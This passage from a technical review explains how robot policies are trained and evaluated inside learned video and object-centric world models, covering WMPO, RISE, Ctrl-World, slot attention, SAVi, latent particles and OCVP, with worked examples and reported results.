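5. Test the updated VLA on the real robot. Some systems then return to step 2.

Dreamer's policies learn from latent states, but these systems decode every rollout into images. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *WMPO* that a vision-language-action model (VLA) has learned to interpret real photographs and video, and could not apply that knowledge to the latent state of an unrelated model.

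Scoring the rollouts is harder than it would be in a physics simulator. A simulator stores the position of every block, so a short program can check whether the red one is in the tray. A video model produces only pixels, and something has to judge success from them. Developers have tried four kinds of judge:

- WMPO trains a classifier to recognise the end of a successful attempt.
- RISE, a system from February 2026, trains a network to estimate progress at every frame.
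- *World-Env* (2025) asks a pretrained vision-language model to compare the frames with the instruction. It calculates the arm's next pose geometrically from the commands, so its video model has to predict only the resulting image.
- Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, had people judge the rollouts.

A policy can learn to exploit an automatic judge's mistakes, as with the vision-language model that rewarded unfinished nut assembly. Human judges are harder to fool, but they cannot score the very large number of rollouts that reinforcement learning may need.

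### WMPO: imagining the whole attempt

WMPO generates each attempt from beginning to end. Its video model predicts eight frames at a time from the previous four frames and the next action chunk. Like Dreamer 4's world model, it trains on slightly noisy earlier frames. Zhu and colleagues report stable rollouts of hundreds of frames.

The reward classifier scores clips of eight frames. Its positive examples are the final clips of successful real attempts, and its negative examples are earlier clips from those attempts and any clips from failed ones. An imagined attempt counts as successful if a single clip scores above a threshold, so one false positive is enough to make a failed attempt count as a success. If the classifier wrongly accepted one clip in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would accept about 18% of failed attempts containing 200 clips. Zhu and colleagues set the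 threshold on validation data, and the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 on every simulated task.

The policy learns through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method better known from training language models. The program generates a group of attempts from the same starting image and computes for each

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

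where Rᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight have the same result, they provide no comparison and the program discards them. The method needs many attempts from an identical starting state, which a video model can provide easily and a real table cannot.

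The physical robot had to fit a square piece onto a peg with 5 mm of clearance. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT, a public VLA, on 200 demonstrations, then recorded 128 of its own attempts. They used the recordings to adapt the video model and to train the policy inside it. In 30 real trials each, the original policy succeeded 53% of the time, WMPO 70%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of successful and failed recordings, 60%. WMPO had five more successes than the original policy, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +41 percentage points, so the real experiment alone is weak evidence that WMPO improves the policy.

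The evidence from simulation is stronger. On four simulated assembly tasks, WMPO raised average success from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 recorded attempts and to 57.6% with 1,280. DPO reached 42.4% with 1,280. In simulation, the WMPO policy also learned to recover from collisions. The original policy kept pushing a misaligned piece against the peg until time ran out, while the WMPO policy lifted the piece, realigned it and tried again.

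### RISE: separating dynamics from progress

In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) generate at most two action chunks from each recorded state, and a separate network estimates whether those actions brought the task closer to completion. They avoid generating whole attempts because, they argue, judging final success would require longer predictions than the video model can reliably make. Zhu and colleagues argue the opposite, that short rollouts make accurate rewards hard to define and invite exploitation. The two systems use different robots, tasks and models, so their results do not settle the disagreement.

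The dynamics model predicts images from several cameras. To make it follow the actions closely, Yang and colleagues fill each training batch with many different actions from a few tasks, instead of a few examples from many tasks. On recordings of their own tasks, this reduced the error in predicted motion from 0.68 to 0.54. It also raised success on the real robot, even though Fréchet video distance, a measure of visual realism, worsened slightly, from 61 to 67.

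The progress model V trains on two targets. The first is the fraction of a demonstration that has passed, t/T, so an image halfway through should score about 0.5. This target changes smoothly, and a failed grasp may look much like a good one at the same moment. The second target therefore uses temporal-difference learning, the principle behind Dreamer's critic, on recordings that include failures. The final reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure.

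The advantage of an action chunk with H steps is the average predicted value of its frames minus the value of the starting image:

A = (1/H) Σₖ V(ôₜ₊ₖ) − V(oₜ)

For example, if the arm starts at a value of 0.40 and four predicted frames score 0.42, 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54, the advantage is their mean minus the starting value, or 0.08. If the gripper knocks the block away and the frames score 0.41, 0.38, 0.33 and 0.28, the advantage is −0.05. The policy then trains to reproduce each action chunk with its advantage as an extra input. On the real robot, the policy always receives the highest advantage as input, so it generates the kind of action that scored well.

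Yang and colleagues tested RISE on a two-armed AgileX robot. The robot had to sort coloured bricks from a moving conveyor, pack clothes into a backpack and zip it, and close a box by folding its flap and tucking in the tab. They started from π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The table gives success rates on the physical robot in per cent.

| Method | Brick sorting | Backpack packing | Box closing |
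|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| π0.5 with human corrections | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| π0.5 with PPO | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| RECAP, using the same recordings as RISE | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| RISE | 85 | 85 | 95 |

RECAP also trains a policy with advantages as input, but only on real recordings, so the comparison with it best shows what the imagined rollouts added. The success rates on the three tasks differ by 35, 45 and 35 percentage points. The rates change in steps of five points, which suggests 20 trials per task. Even with so few trials, gaps this large on all three tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

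Further real trials with the bricks separated the effects of imagined actions and imagined states. Without either, the policy sorted all the bricks in 35% of trials. Scoring new actions from recorded states raised this to 40%, and letting the policy continue from imagined states raised it to 70%. The complete system had scored 85% in the main comparison, so results evidently vary between experiments. Removing temporal-difference learning from the progress model cut success from 70% to 35%, and removing the dynamics model's pretraining cut it to 15%.

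RISE still depends on real recordings. Success at sorting was 5% when they made up only 10% of the policy's training data, 50% when they made up 60%, and 30% when they made up 90%. The method also needs a lot of computation. Pretraining the dynamics model took about seven days on 16 H100 graphics processors, and adapting it to the target tasks took three more days on eight.

### Trajectories from one model, gradients from another

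WMPO and RISE treat the video model as a black box and learn from the scores of its rollouts. The original Dreamer instead backpropagated through its world model, which usually requires fewer rollouts but takes a lot of memory and time with a large video model. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, measured 45.6 gigabytes of memory and 1.5 seconds for a single 16-step rollout.

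They therefore use two models. A large "global" diffusion model generates the frames. An encoder turns each frame into the latent state of a small "local" model, an RSSM like DreamerV3's, and the local model supplies the derivatives at that state:

dsₜ₊₁/dθ = ∂f/∂s · dsₜ/dθ + ∂f/∂a · daₜ/dθ

Here f is the local model and θ stands for the policy's parameters. The local model has to be accurate for only one step at a time, because the next frame always comes from the global model.

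The sign of the reward gradient can depend on which model's prediction is used to calculate it. Suppose an arm should push a block to the 10 cm mark, and the reward is −(x − 10)², where x is the block's final position in cm. With the current push, the block would stop at 12 cm, as the global model predicts, but the local model predicts 8 cm. Suppose also that the local model is right that pushing 1 cm further moves the block 0.9 cm further. At the local model's prediction, the gradient is −2 × (8 − 10) × 0.9 = 3.6, which would wrongly lengthen the push. At the global model's prediction, it is −2 × (12 − 10) × 0.9 = −3.6, which would correctly shorten it.

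The policies learned from scratch inside the models, without copying demonstrations. Each method had ten real trials per task:

| Task and robot | Recorded data | Coupled models | PPO in the global model | Behaviour cloning | Local model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, Flexiv arm | 4 hours | 9 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Push a cube into a goal, Go2 four-legged robot | 12 hours | 9 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Grasp a box by its handle and lift it, G1 humanoid | 20.9 hours | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

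Behaviour cloning's six successes on the cube task meet only an easier criterion, because the cube came close to the goal but never fully entered it. On the humanoid, eight successes against seven is no real difference. The advantage over PPO is much clearer, even though PPO used at least six times as many imagined steps.

The local model failed in all 30 trials when it generated the rollouts by itself. In one comparison with a recording, it predicted the cube where there was none. DayDreamer succeeded with an RSSM, so these failures do not mean that RSSMs are unsuitable for real robots. DayDreamer used rollouts of about 16 steps and kept adding new experience, while Amigo and colleagues used much longer rollouts and a fixed set of recordings for most of their training.

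Even the global model, with 1.4 billion parameters for the humanoid task, had errors that the policy exploited. In some imagined rollouts the box jumped into the robot's hand, and in others it slid towards a hand that was far away. Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real humanoid, recorded what happened and fine-tuned the model on the recordings. They did this seven times, which added 4.4 hours of data. Dreamer makes the same correction after each real episode instead of in a few large batches.

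### Whether better rollouts train better policies

The systems differ in their policies, rewards and data as well as their world models, so a gain on real hardware does not show how much faithful rollouts contributed. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the world model by comparing Ctrl-World with WorldSync, a model designed to follow actions more accurately. The comparison uses the same initial policies, training procedure, and amounts of real interaction and imagined experience for both.

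In a real cup-stacking task, both policies began with a 48% success rate. After two rounds of training, the policy trained with WorldSync reached 68% and the one trained with Ctrl-World reached 56%. With 25 trials each, they differed by only three successes, but WorldSync finished 12 to 24 percentage points ahead on all four real tasks, which is harder to attribute to luck. In a simulated task of emptying a bin, both policies started at 52%, and the success rate rose to 65% with WorldSync and 57% with Ctrl-World.

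*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a larger improvement but does not compare world models in this way. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The strongest alternative, π0.5, reached 61.4%.

Some policy improvements require little precision from the world model. Guo and colleagues used Ctrl-World to teach π0.5 unfamiliar instructions and objects. They generated 400 rollouts per task, varying the wording of the instruction or the arm's starting position, and human judges selected 25 to 50 successful ones. Fine-tuning π0.5 on these raised its success rate on the real robot from 38.7% to 83.4%. For this, the world model mainly has to show the arm approaching the right object. Guo and colleagues do not expect it to be accurate enough to improve how the policy executes familiar instructions,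 where small errors in contact matter more.

### Learning from predicted consequences without rollouts

RISE and WMPO use their world models only during training, so the models don't slow the policy down on the robot. ActEffect, from the Chinese company 光象科技 and a group at Tsinghua University, also removes its model before deployment, but it doesn't train on chains of imagined steps. According to the technology outlet QbitAI (2026), the policy proposes three complete action sequences for each moment in a recorded demonstration: a quick first guess, a rough plan and a refined version of that plan. The world model then predicts the result of each sequence from the current image and the actions, without access to the instruction.

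These predictions are features from DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, and training compares them with the features of what happened next in the recording. A ranking loss requires each successive proposal, from first guess to rough plan to refined plan, to have a predicted result closer to the real one. A stop-gradient prevents the policy from meeting this requirement by making the earlier proposals worse.

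All of ActEffect's published results come from simulation. It succeeded in 98.8% of trials on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, and 80.3% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes factors such as the camera angle, lighting and layout. Without feedback from the world model, its LIBERO score was 1.8 percentage points lower, at 97.0%. QbitAI overstates ActEffect's lead on LIBERO-Plus by comparing it with Fast-WAM, which scored 51.5%. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) lists OpenVLA-OFT, which has no world model, at 69.6%. The company's robot has worked at a car-welding station for 21.5 hours without an error, but that result is for its wider industrial system, not ActEffect.

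The same comparison tested four ways of adding a world model to a VLA. All four improved success on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. In RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, they helped most on long tasks, but three of the four slightly lowered success on short ones.

*Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) tested a related method, in which π0.5 was also trained to help a 2.2-billion-parameter network predict future video. With 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, success on real robots rose from 34 of 80 trials (42.5%) to 49 of 80 (61.25%). The policy never practised in the predicted video, so the result supports using prediction to learn useful features, but it is not evidence for imagination training.

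### Ranking policies before real tests

Testing ten versions of a policy 30 times each takes 300 trials on a real robot. If a world model could rank the versions first, only the best few would have to run on the robot. To rank them, a laboratory starts each version from real images, lets it act inside the model and counts the successes.

The estimated success rates do not have to be correct, as long as they put the policies in the right order. Researchers often report two measures. Pearson's correlation, r, shows how closely the estimated and real rates follow a straight line, and 1 is a perfect match. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures the cost of ranking errors. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success between that policy and any other that the model has placed on the wrong side of it, and then averages these differences. A made-up example shows how the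 measures work:

| | Real success | Estimate from model A | Estimate from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| Policy 2 | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Policy 3 | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Correlation with real success | – | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| MMRV (percentage points) | – | 0 | 13 |

Model B's estimates are closer to the real rates, but it would select the second-best policy. Model A underestimates every policy's rate but still selects the best policy.

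Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with Ctrl-World. They ran three public VLAs, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, on a real arm and in the model, starting from the same observations. The tasks included folding a towel, closing a laptop and wiping a table. The policies' instruction-following rates in the model correlated closely with their rates on the real arm. However, the model underestimated how often they completed the tasks. It simulated collisions, sliding and rotation inaccurately, and it sometimes failed to show a policy retrying after a missed grasp.

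MiraBench found the opposite bias, toward success, in other models, so a developer cannot assume that a model errs in a particular direction. The comparison also covered only three policies, which a random ordering would rank correctly one time in six. It does not show whether Ctrl-World could distinguish between policies of nearly equal skill.

Companies are building similar tools. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's video generator to evaluate Google's robot policies. Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* compares generated rollouts with real trials from RoboArena, a shared robot benchmark. Runway gives the limit as 30 seconds for its own model and eight seconds for Google's. Many household tasks take longer than 30 seconds, and in WorldOracle's tests the ranking of the world models changed between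 30 seconds and two minutes.

### Simulators rebuilt from real scenes

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes another way to train and test policies, which is to reconstruct the real scene in a simulator. The company records the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations, then builds an interactive copy of the task. It can produce thousands of versions by varying the arrangement of objects, the clutter, the physics and the camera position. To check a copy, it runs the same sequence of actions in the simulator and on the real robot and compares the results, much as WorldOracle does for video models.

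World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations worked on several real robots, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better and where they would fail. According to Renascence's *World Labs turns one real world robot task into thousands*, five kinds of robot each ran for an hour without human intervention. This shows some reliability but not how often the robots succeeded at their tasks, and World Labs had not published results for less controlled everyday settings.

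NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* gives real success rates for its own reconstructed scenes, in per cent:

| Training data | Stack dishware | Store a marker | Put away trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 88 | 24 | 20 |
| Real only | 100 | 60 | 56 |
| Both | 100 | 92 | 92 |

On two of the three tasks, simulated data alone did much worse than a small amount of real data, and the combination did far better than either. Yang and colleagues likewise found that imagined rollouts helped most when the policy also trained on a substantial share of real recordings.

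Each new scene takes work to reconstruct. World Labs points out that the weight and friction of objects may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging deform in ways simple models do not capture. But a simulator usually stores each object separately, with its own shape and position, so an orange ball cannot turn green halfway through a rollout, as one did in DayDreamer's model.

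## How a scene is divided into objects and predicted object by object

An object-centric world model starts with camera images rather than the list of objects a simulator has, so it has to find the objects before it can predict what each one will do. It usually has no labels to learn from. Most current models find the objects with slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*.

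### Slots that compete for the image

A convolutional network first turns the image into N feature vectors x₁ … x_N, each describing one small region and its position. The model also has K slots, s₁ … s_K, which start as random draws from a single learned Gaussian. It then assigns regions to slots by repeating the following steps three times.

1. Compare every region i with every slot j. The score is Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps to vectors of length D.
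2. Divide each region among the slots: Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over all slots.
3. For each slot, average the regions by its share of them: uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ), with Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₗ Aₗⱼ. Here the sum in W runs over all regions, and v is a third linear map.
4. Update the slot from its old value and this average, sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ). The GRU is a small recurrent network that all slots share.

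Step 2 makes the slots compete. Their shares of each region add up to 100%, so if one slot takes 90% of a region, the others share the remaining 10%. Ordinary attention normalises over the regions instead, so each slot spreads its attention over the image independently, and several slots can attend to the same object. When Locatello and colleagues normalised over regions, performance fell significantly on both tasks they tried.

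During training, a decoder turns each slot separately into a small picture and a mask. A softmax over the slots converts the masks into weights at every pixel, and the weighted sum of the pictures is the reconstruction. The loss is the squared error between this reconstruction and the original image, and it includes no information about where the objects are. Using one slot per object probably works well because a single vector can describe one red block more easily than half a red block and half a blue one.

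### The red block in slot attention

Suppose the image contains only the red block and a blue one, and each block covers two regions. Each region's feature vector has two numbers, redness and blueness, and is (3, 0) for a red region and (0, 3) for a blue one. Two slots start at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), so both happen to be closer to red than to blue. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the learned maps and replace each slot with its weighted average u.

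In the first round, a red region scores 3 × 0.8/√2 = 1.70 with slot 1 and 1.27 with slot 2, so slot 1 takes 60% of it. A blue region scores 0.42 with slot 1 and 0.85 with slot 2, so slot 2 takes 60% of it. Slot 2 therefore moves towards blue, even though it started closer to red. The table shows how much of each slot's average comes from the red block.

| Round | Slot 1, competing | Slot 2, competing | Slot 1, ordinary attention | Slot 2, ordinary attention |
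|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 78% | 60% |
| 2 | 79% | 21% | 97% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 100% | 98% |

With ordinary attention, both slots end up describing the red block and neither describes the blue one.

The full model behaves similarly. After one round a slot may contain parts of several objects, but by the second it has specialised in one object. On images of up to six simple shapes, the model's masks matched the true objects with an adjusted Rand index of 98.8%. This index is 0 for random groupings of pixels and 100% for perfect ones. A version without the learned maps and the GRU, which is similar to the example, scored 75.5%.

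Position can distinguish two blue blocks even though their colour is the same. Removing the position information clearly lowered the model's score. The model did not need colour for these shapes, since it scored 98.5% on greyscale images.

The number of slots only has to be a rough upper bound on the number of objects, because spare slots capture only background. The order of the slots is arbitrary, so a red block may be in slot 2 after one random initialization and in slot 5 after another. This complicates everything that later uses the slots.

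### Following objects through a video

If slot attention starts from random slots on every frame, the red block can change slots from one frame to the next. Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, addressed this with SAVi, a model that alternates between two steps. A predictor, a small transformer that lets the slots exchange information, estimates where each slot's object will be in the next frame. A corrector then runs slot attention on that frame, starting from the predicted slots instead of random ones. The slot that held the red block therefore starts close to it and usually ends up with the same regions.

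CATER is a set of synthetic videos of simple shapes. On these videos, slot attention applied to each frame separately scored 7.3% on a version of the Rand index that requires each object to keep its slot for the whole video, while SAVi scored 92.8%. SAVi trained on six-frame clips but remained accurate on longer ones.

SAVi failed on more realistic videos, which showed scanned household objects in front of photographed backgrounds. Its slots stayed on fixed areas of the image, often a rectangle or a stripe, as objects moved through them. Kipf and colleagues solved this by training the model to predict optical flow (the movement of each pixel between frames) instead of colours, and by giving it a hint about each object's location in the first frame. The model scored 70.4% with full masks as hints, 77.4% with bounding boxes and 78.3% with a single point per object, so precise outlines were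 unnecessary.

A laboratory could supply such hints by marking each block once at the start of an episode. Optical flow is less convenient for a tabletop because it separates objects that move, and most blocks stay still until the robot touches them. *SAVi++* (2022) instead uses depth, which also distinguishes stationary objects. It needs depth measurements at only some of the pixels during training, and it learned to segment objects consistently in real-world video.

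*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes another approach, DINOSAUR, in which the slots reconstruct features from DINO, a pretrained vision network, instead of the image itself. The lit and shaded sides of a block differ in colour, but their DINO features may be more alike, which would make it easier to put both sides in one slot. *QASA* (2026) credits the switch to pretrained features with extending slot attention to real images.

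Pretrained features leave some problems unsolved. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, argue that slot attention still relies too much on low-level features and too little on semantic information. They also point out that existing methods need stable features during training, which prevents the encoder from adapting to the task. A robotics team that starts from a frozen vision network may therefore be limited to what that network captures about the objects in its scenes.

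### Particles with an explicit position

A slot is an unlabelled vector, and nothing marks which of its numbers describe position. Latent particles make this explicit. In the version that Daniel and Tamar (2023) developed for *DDLP*, a particle is

z = (position, scale, depth, transparency, appearance)

with two numbers each for position and scale, one each for depth and transparency, and a longer vector for appearance. A separate particle describes the background.

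To find particles, a network proposes one point of interest in each patch of the image. It crops a small window around each selected point and encodes the window's contents. The decoder draws a small picture for each particle, scales it and places it at the particle's position. Depth determines which pictures cover others, and a transparency value near zero hides a particle. A person can therefore see where the model has placed a red block, or move it. Daniel and Tamar changed a ball's position in the latent state and had the model predict the resulting collisions.

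Each particle also needs to keep the same identity from frame to frame, so DDLP looks for it in a small window around its previous position. In a test with three bouncing balls, the position error summed over the first ten predicted steps was 0.149 with this tracking and 2.736 without it. The method assumes that objects move only a little between frames, so it has trouble when a new object enters the scene.

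*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) removed the tracking. Its model, LPWM, keeps one particle for every patch and lets it move only within an area around that patch. This allows the encoder to process all frames in parallel, but it weakens the link between particles and objects, since a block that slides across the whole table probably has to be represented by different particles along the way.

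LPWM also gives each particle its own source of randomness, called a latent action. During training, one part of the network infers each particle's latent action from the next frame, and another learns to predict a distribution over latent actions from the past alone. During a rollout, the model samples from that distribution. If a tall block could fall either way, the model can sample a direction for that block without altering its prediction for the others. Daniel and colleagues found that good performance required a latent action for each particle rather than one for the whole scene.

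### One rule for every object

Once a model has divided the scene, it can predict each object's next state with the same function. The simplest form is an interaction network, a type of graph neural network. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019) used one in their *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, or C-SWM:

eᵢⱼ = f_edge(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Δzⱼ = f_node(zⱼ, aⱼ, Σᵢ≠ⱼ eᵢⱼ)

The edge function computes how object i affects object j. The node function combines these effects with object j's own state and the action aⱼ to predict the change Δzⱼ, so the new state is zⱼ + Δzⱼ. Suppose the gripper pushes a blue block into the red one. The edge from blue to red should have no effect until the blocks touch, and then it should make the red block move. The model uses the same two functions for all objects, so adding a block requires more computation but no new parameters.

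C-SWM avoids pixel reconstruction because it can ignore small objects that matter. It minimises

L = H + max(0, 1 − H̃)

H is the average squared distance between the predicted object states and the encodings of the real next image. H̃ is the distance between those encodings and the encodings of a random image from the recordings. Minimising H makes predictions accurate, while the term containing H̃ prevents collapse by pushing the encodings of different scenes at least 1 apart.

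This loss does not guarantee a sensible division into objects. *Slot Structured World Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which C-SWM picked the correct future state from a set of candidates 100% of the time, even ten steps ahead. But its encoder had failed to assign each object to a single slot, and consecutive states were only about 0.00001 apart. A model can therefore score perfectly on such a test even when its latent state contains almost nothing useful about individual objects.

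*Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2019) introduced OP3, which applies a shared function to every object when finding and drawing objects as well as when predicting them. OP3 learned how blocks fall, then planned how to build towers it had not seen, including some with more blocks than in training. It was two to three times as accurate as a leading video prediction model that did not represent objects separately. However, OP3 chose among predefined high-level actions, which is easier than controlling an arm's joints.

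### Attention over time and between objects

If an interaction network takes only the latest state as input, that state must include velocity. Later models use transformers, which can take several frames as input. SlotFormer, by Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), puts the slots from all recent frames into one transformer and predicts the next set. Slots from the same frame share a time label and have no label for their position in the list, so reordering them changes only the order of the predictions.

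*Object-Centric Video Prediction via Decoupling of Object Dynamics and Interactions* (Villar-Corrales, Wahdan and Behnke, 2023) splits this process between two kinds of attention. In its model, OCVP, temporal attention updates the red block's slot using only that slot's past, which can show that the block is sliding to the right. Relational attention updates the slot using the other slots at the same time step, which can show that another block is in the way. One version of OCVP applies the two in sequence, and another applies them in parallel.

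With seven slots and ten frames, attention over all slots and frames together compares 70 × 70 = 4,900 pairs. Using temporal attention across the frames of each slot and relational attention across the slots in each frame reduces this to 7 × 10² + 10 × 7² = 1,190. Separating the two hardly changed accuracy. Over 25 predicted frames of colliding shapes, the version that applies them in sequence reached a PSNR of 30.93, and a SlotFormer-style transformer reached 30.87. The separation also made the predictions easier to inspect. When objects collided, relational attention concentrated on the objects nearby.

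Two other choices mattered more. OCVP predicts the change in each slot and adds it to the old value, which makes it easy to keep a block's colour the same. When it didn't add the old value, PSNR fell from 30.93 to 29.35. OCVP also trains on its own predicted slots. When it trained on the correct slots at every step instead, PSNR fell to 27.67.

### Adding the robot's action

C-SWM gives each object its own action and sets the action to zero for objects that the robot does not move directly. This works in a grid world where an agent selects a block and shifts it. A real arm's only action is a motor command, and whether that command moves a particular block depends on where the gripper is.

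Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) adapted OCVP to take actions as input for *Slot-MPC*, a planner that outperformed planners that don't divide the latent state into slots on simulated manipulation tasks. A learned linear map turns the action into a vector of the same size as the model's internal representation of a slot, and the model adds this vector to every slot. Nothing specifies which slot is the robot, so the model has to learn during training that the action moves the gripper's slot and affects the red block only through contact. Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) also built an action-conditioned OCVP for *SOLD*, which trains a policy on imagined rollouts and on average outperformed DreamerV3 in simulated tasks.

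SlotFormer, OCVP, SOLD and Slot-MPC all train their predictor on a combination of two errors:

L = Σₜ { λ_img ‖X̂ₜ − Xₜ‖² + λ_slot ‖Ŝₜ − E(Xₜ)‖² }

Xₜ is the real image, X̂ₜ is the image decoded from the predicted slots Ŝₜ, and E(Xₜ) is the set of slots that SAVi's encoder extracts from the real image. The slot error keeps the predictions in a form the decoder and policy can use. The image error helps preserve visible properties such as colour and shape.

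The slot error also gives small objects more weight than a pixel error does. With seven slots, the red block accounts for a seventh of the terms in the slot error, however few pixels it covers. The block gets this weight only if the encoder has given it a slot, and an encoder that learned from pixels may miss small objects.

Dividing a scene into objects also depends on recordings that show what the robot will later do. SOLD first trains its encoder on random movements, which may never lift a block. Mosbach and colleagues therefore let the encoder keep learning with the policy, so the slots can adapt to new situations.

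### Pooling slots for the reward, actor and critic

Dreamer's reward head, actor and critic each take one vector as input. Joining seven slots end to end would produce such a vector, but it would change whenever the slots changed order. The same scene could appear in 7! = 5,040 forms, and an actor that had learned to grasp the red block when slot 2 represented it might fail when slot 5 did.

Rewards, values and actions can be predicted by a module whose output does not depend on the order of the slots. Adding the slots together would meet this requirement, but it would mix their contents before the network could compare the gripper's position with the red block's. SOLD instead uses a Slot Aggregation Transformer, in which an extra output token attends to the slots from the current and earlier frames and gives more weight to recent ones. A small network then turns the token into a reward,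 a value or an action. The reward head, actor and critic each have their own transformer, since the slots that matter for choosing a movement may differ from those that determine the reward.

In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) do the same for particles in a model called DLPWM. They tried both a graph network and a transformer for pooling. DLPWM's policies did worse than DreamerV3's.

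### Matching slots to a goal

A planner that works towards a goal image has a similar problem, because the predicted slots and the goal's slots may be in different orders. Suppose each slot contains two numbers, a colour (1 for red, 0 for blue) and a position along the table. The model predicts (1, 3) and (0, 8), while the goal's slots are (0, 8) and (1, 5). Comparing them in order gives a squared distance of 26 + 10 = 36. Pairing them by colour gives 4 + 0 = 4, which is correct because the red block is two units from its goal and the blue block is already at its goal.

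Slot-MPC uses Hungarian matching, a standard procedure, to find the pairing with the lowest total distance without trying every possible order. It then minimises the remaining distance.

The pairing with the lowest total can be wrong. If each block ends up where the other should be, the predicted slots are (1, 8) and (0, 5). Pairing them by colour gives 9 + 9 = 18, but pairing them by position gives 1 + 1 = 2. Hungarian matching picks the pairing by position, so the planner treats the task as almost finished. Real slots contain many more numbers, and how often this happens depends on how strongly they represent colour compared with position.

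### Why object latents should make rollouts more faithful

An object-centric model has less to learn because it can use one rule for every pair of objects. If each of five blocks can be in 100 places, there are 10 billion arrangements, too many for any set of recordings to cover. A shared rule for how one block affects another has to cover only 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations of positions. OP3's success with taller towers suggests this advantage is real, at least for simple blocks. The model may still need to apply the rule several times per step when a push travels through a row of touching blocks, because each application passes the push on by only one block.

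Interactions between objects are also rare. Five blocks form ten pairs, but most of the time no two blocks are touching. An error in one block's predicted position should therefore stay with that block, whereas in a holistic latent it might alter any other part of the scene. Transformers over slots encourage this separation but don't enforce it, because relational attention can connect any two slots at every step and has to learn from data when not to.

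Objects should also keep their identity for longer during a rollout. A model that predicts changes to each slot can preserve an object's colour by predicting no change in it, though small errors could still add up over a long rollout. Each object also has its own share of the latent state, so the red block gets as many numbers as a much larger object, such as the tabletop.

Several experiments compare object latents with holistic ones. The table reports LPIPS, which uses the features of a pretrained network to measure how much predicted images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

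| Object-centric model | Holistic model | Videos | Object-centric | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotFormer | The same transformer with patch tokens | Colliding shapes (OBJ3D) | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| SlotFormer | The same transformer with patch tokens | Smaller colliding shapes (CLEVRER) | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| OCVP | PhyDNet | Up to ten colliding shapes (MOVi-A) | 0.082 | 0.168 |
| LPWM | Patch model of equal size | Real robot arm, given its actions (Sketchy) | 0.083 | 0.111 |
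| LPWM | Patch model of equal size | Real robot rearranging objects, given its actions (LanguageTable) | 0.037 | 0.038 |

The object-centric model did better in every row, and the SlotFormer and LPWM comparisons are fairly well controlled. But the advantage almost vanished on LanguageTable, which most resembles the task with the red block. The holistic model sometimes scored better on other measures. PhyDNet beat OCVP on structural similarity, 0.893 against 0.834, and the holistic model PredRNN had a higher PSNR than SlotFormer, although PredRNN's images were blurrier. All these measures average over the whole image, so they are a weak test of whether one small block ended up in the right place.

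### Where the division breaks down

Slot attention groups parts of an image in whatever way helps to reduce its loss, so a slot may represent a block, a colour or a region of the table. On one simple dataset, one of five training runs divided the images into stripes. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that background noise can also draw slots away from objects. If two blocks of the same colour are touching, one slot may cover both because it can reconstruct them well. A rollout would then have to move them as a single object.

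The right division also depends on the task. SAVi could track a pair of toy fists as one object or two, depending on the hint it received. A robot that opens a bottle needs separate slots for the bottle and its cap, but one that only carries the bottle does not.

Objects can swap slots. SAVi sometimes lost track of objects and swapped their identities when one heavily covered another. A gripper also covers a block every time it grasps one. If a red block and a blue block swap slots during an imagined rollout, the error is at least as large as when a holistic model changes a block's colour.

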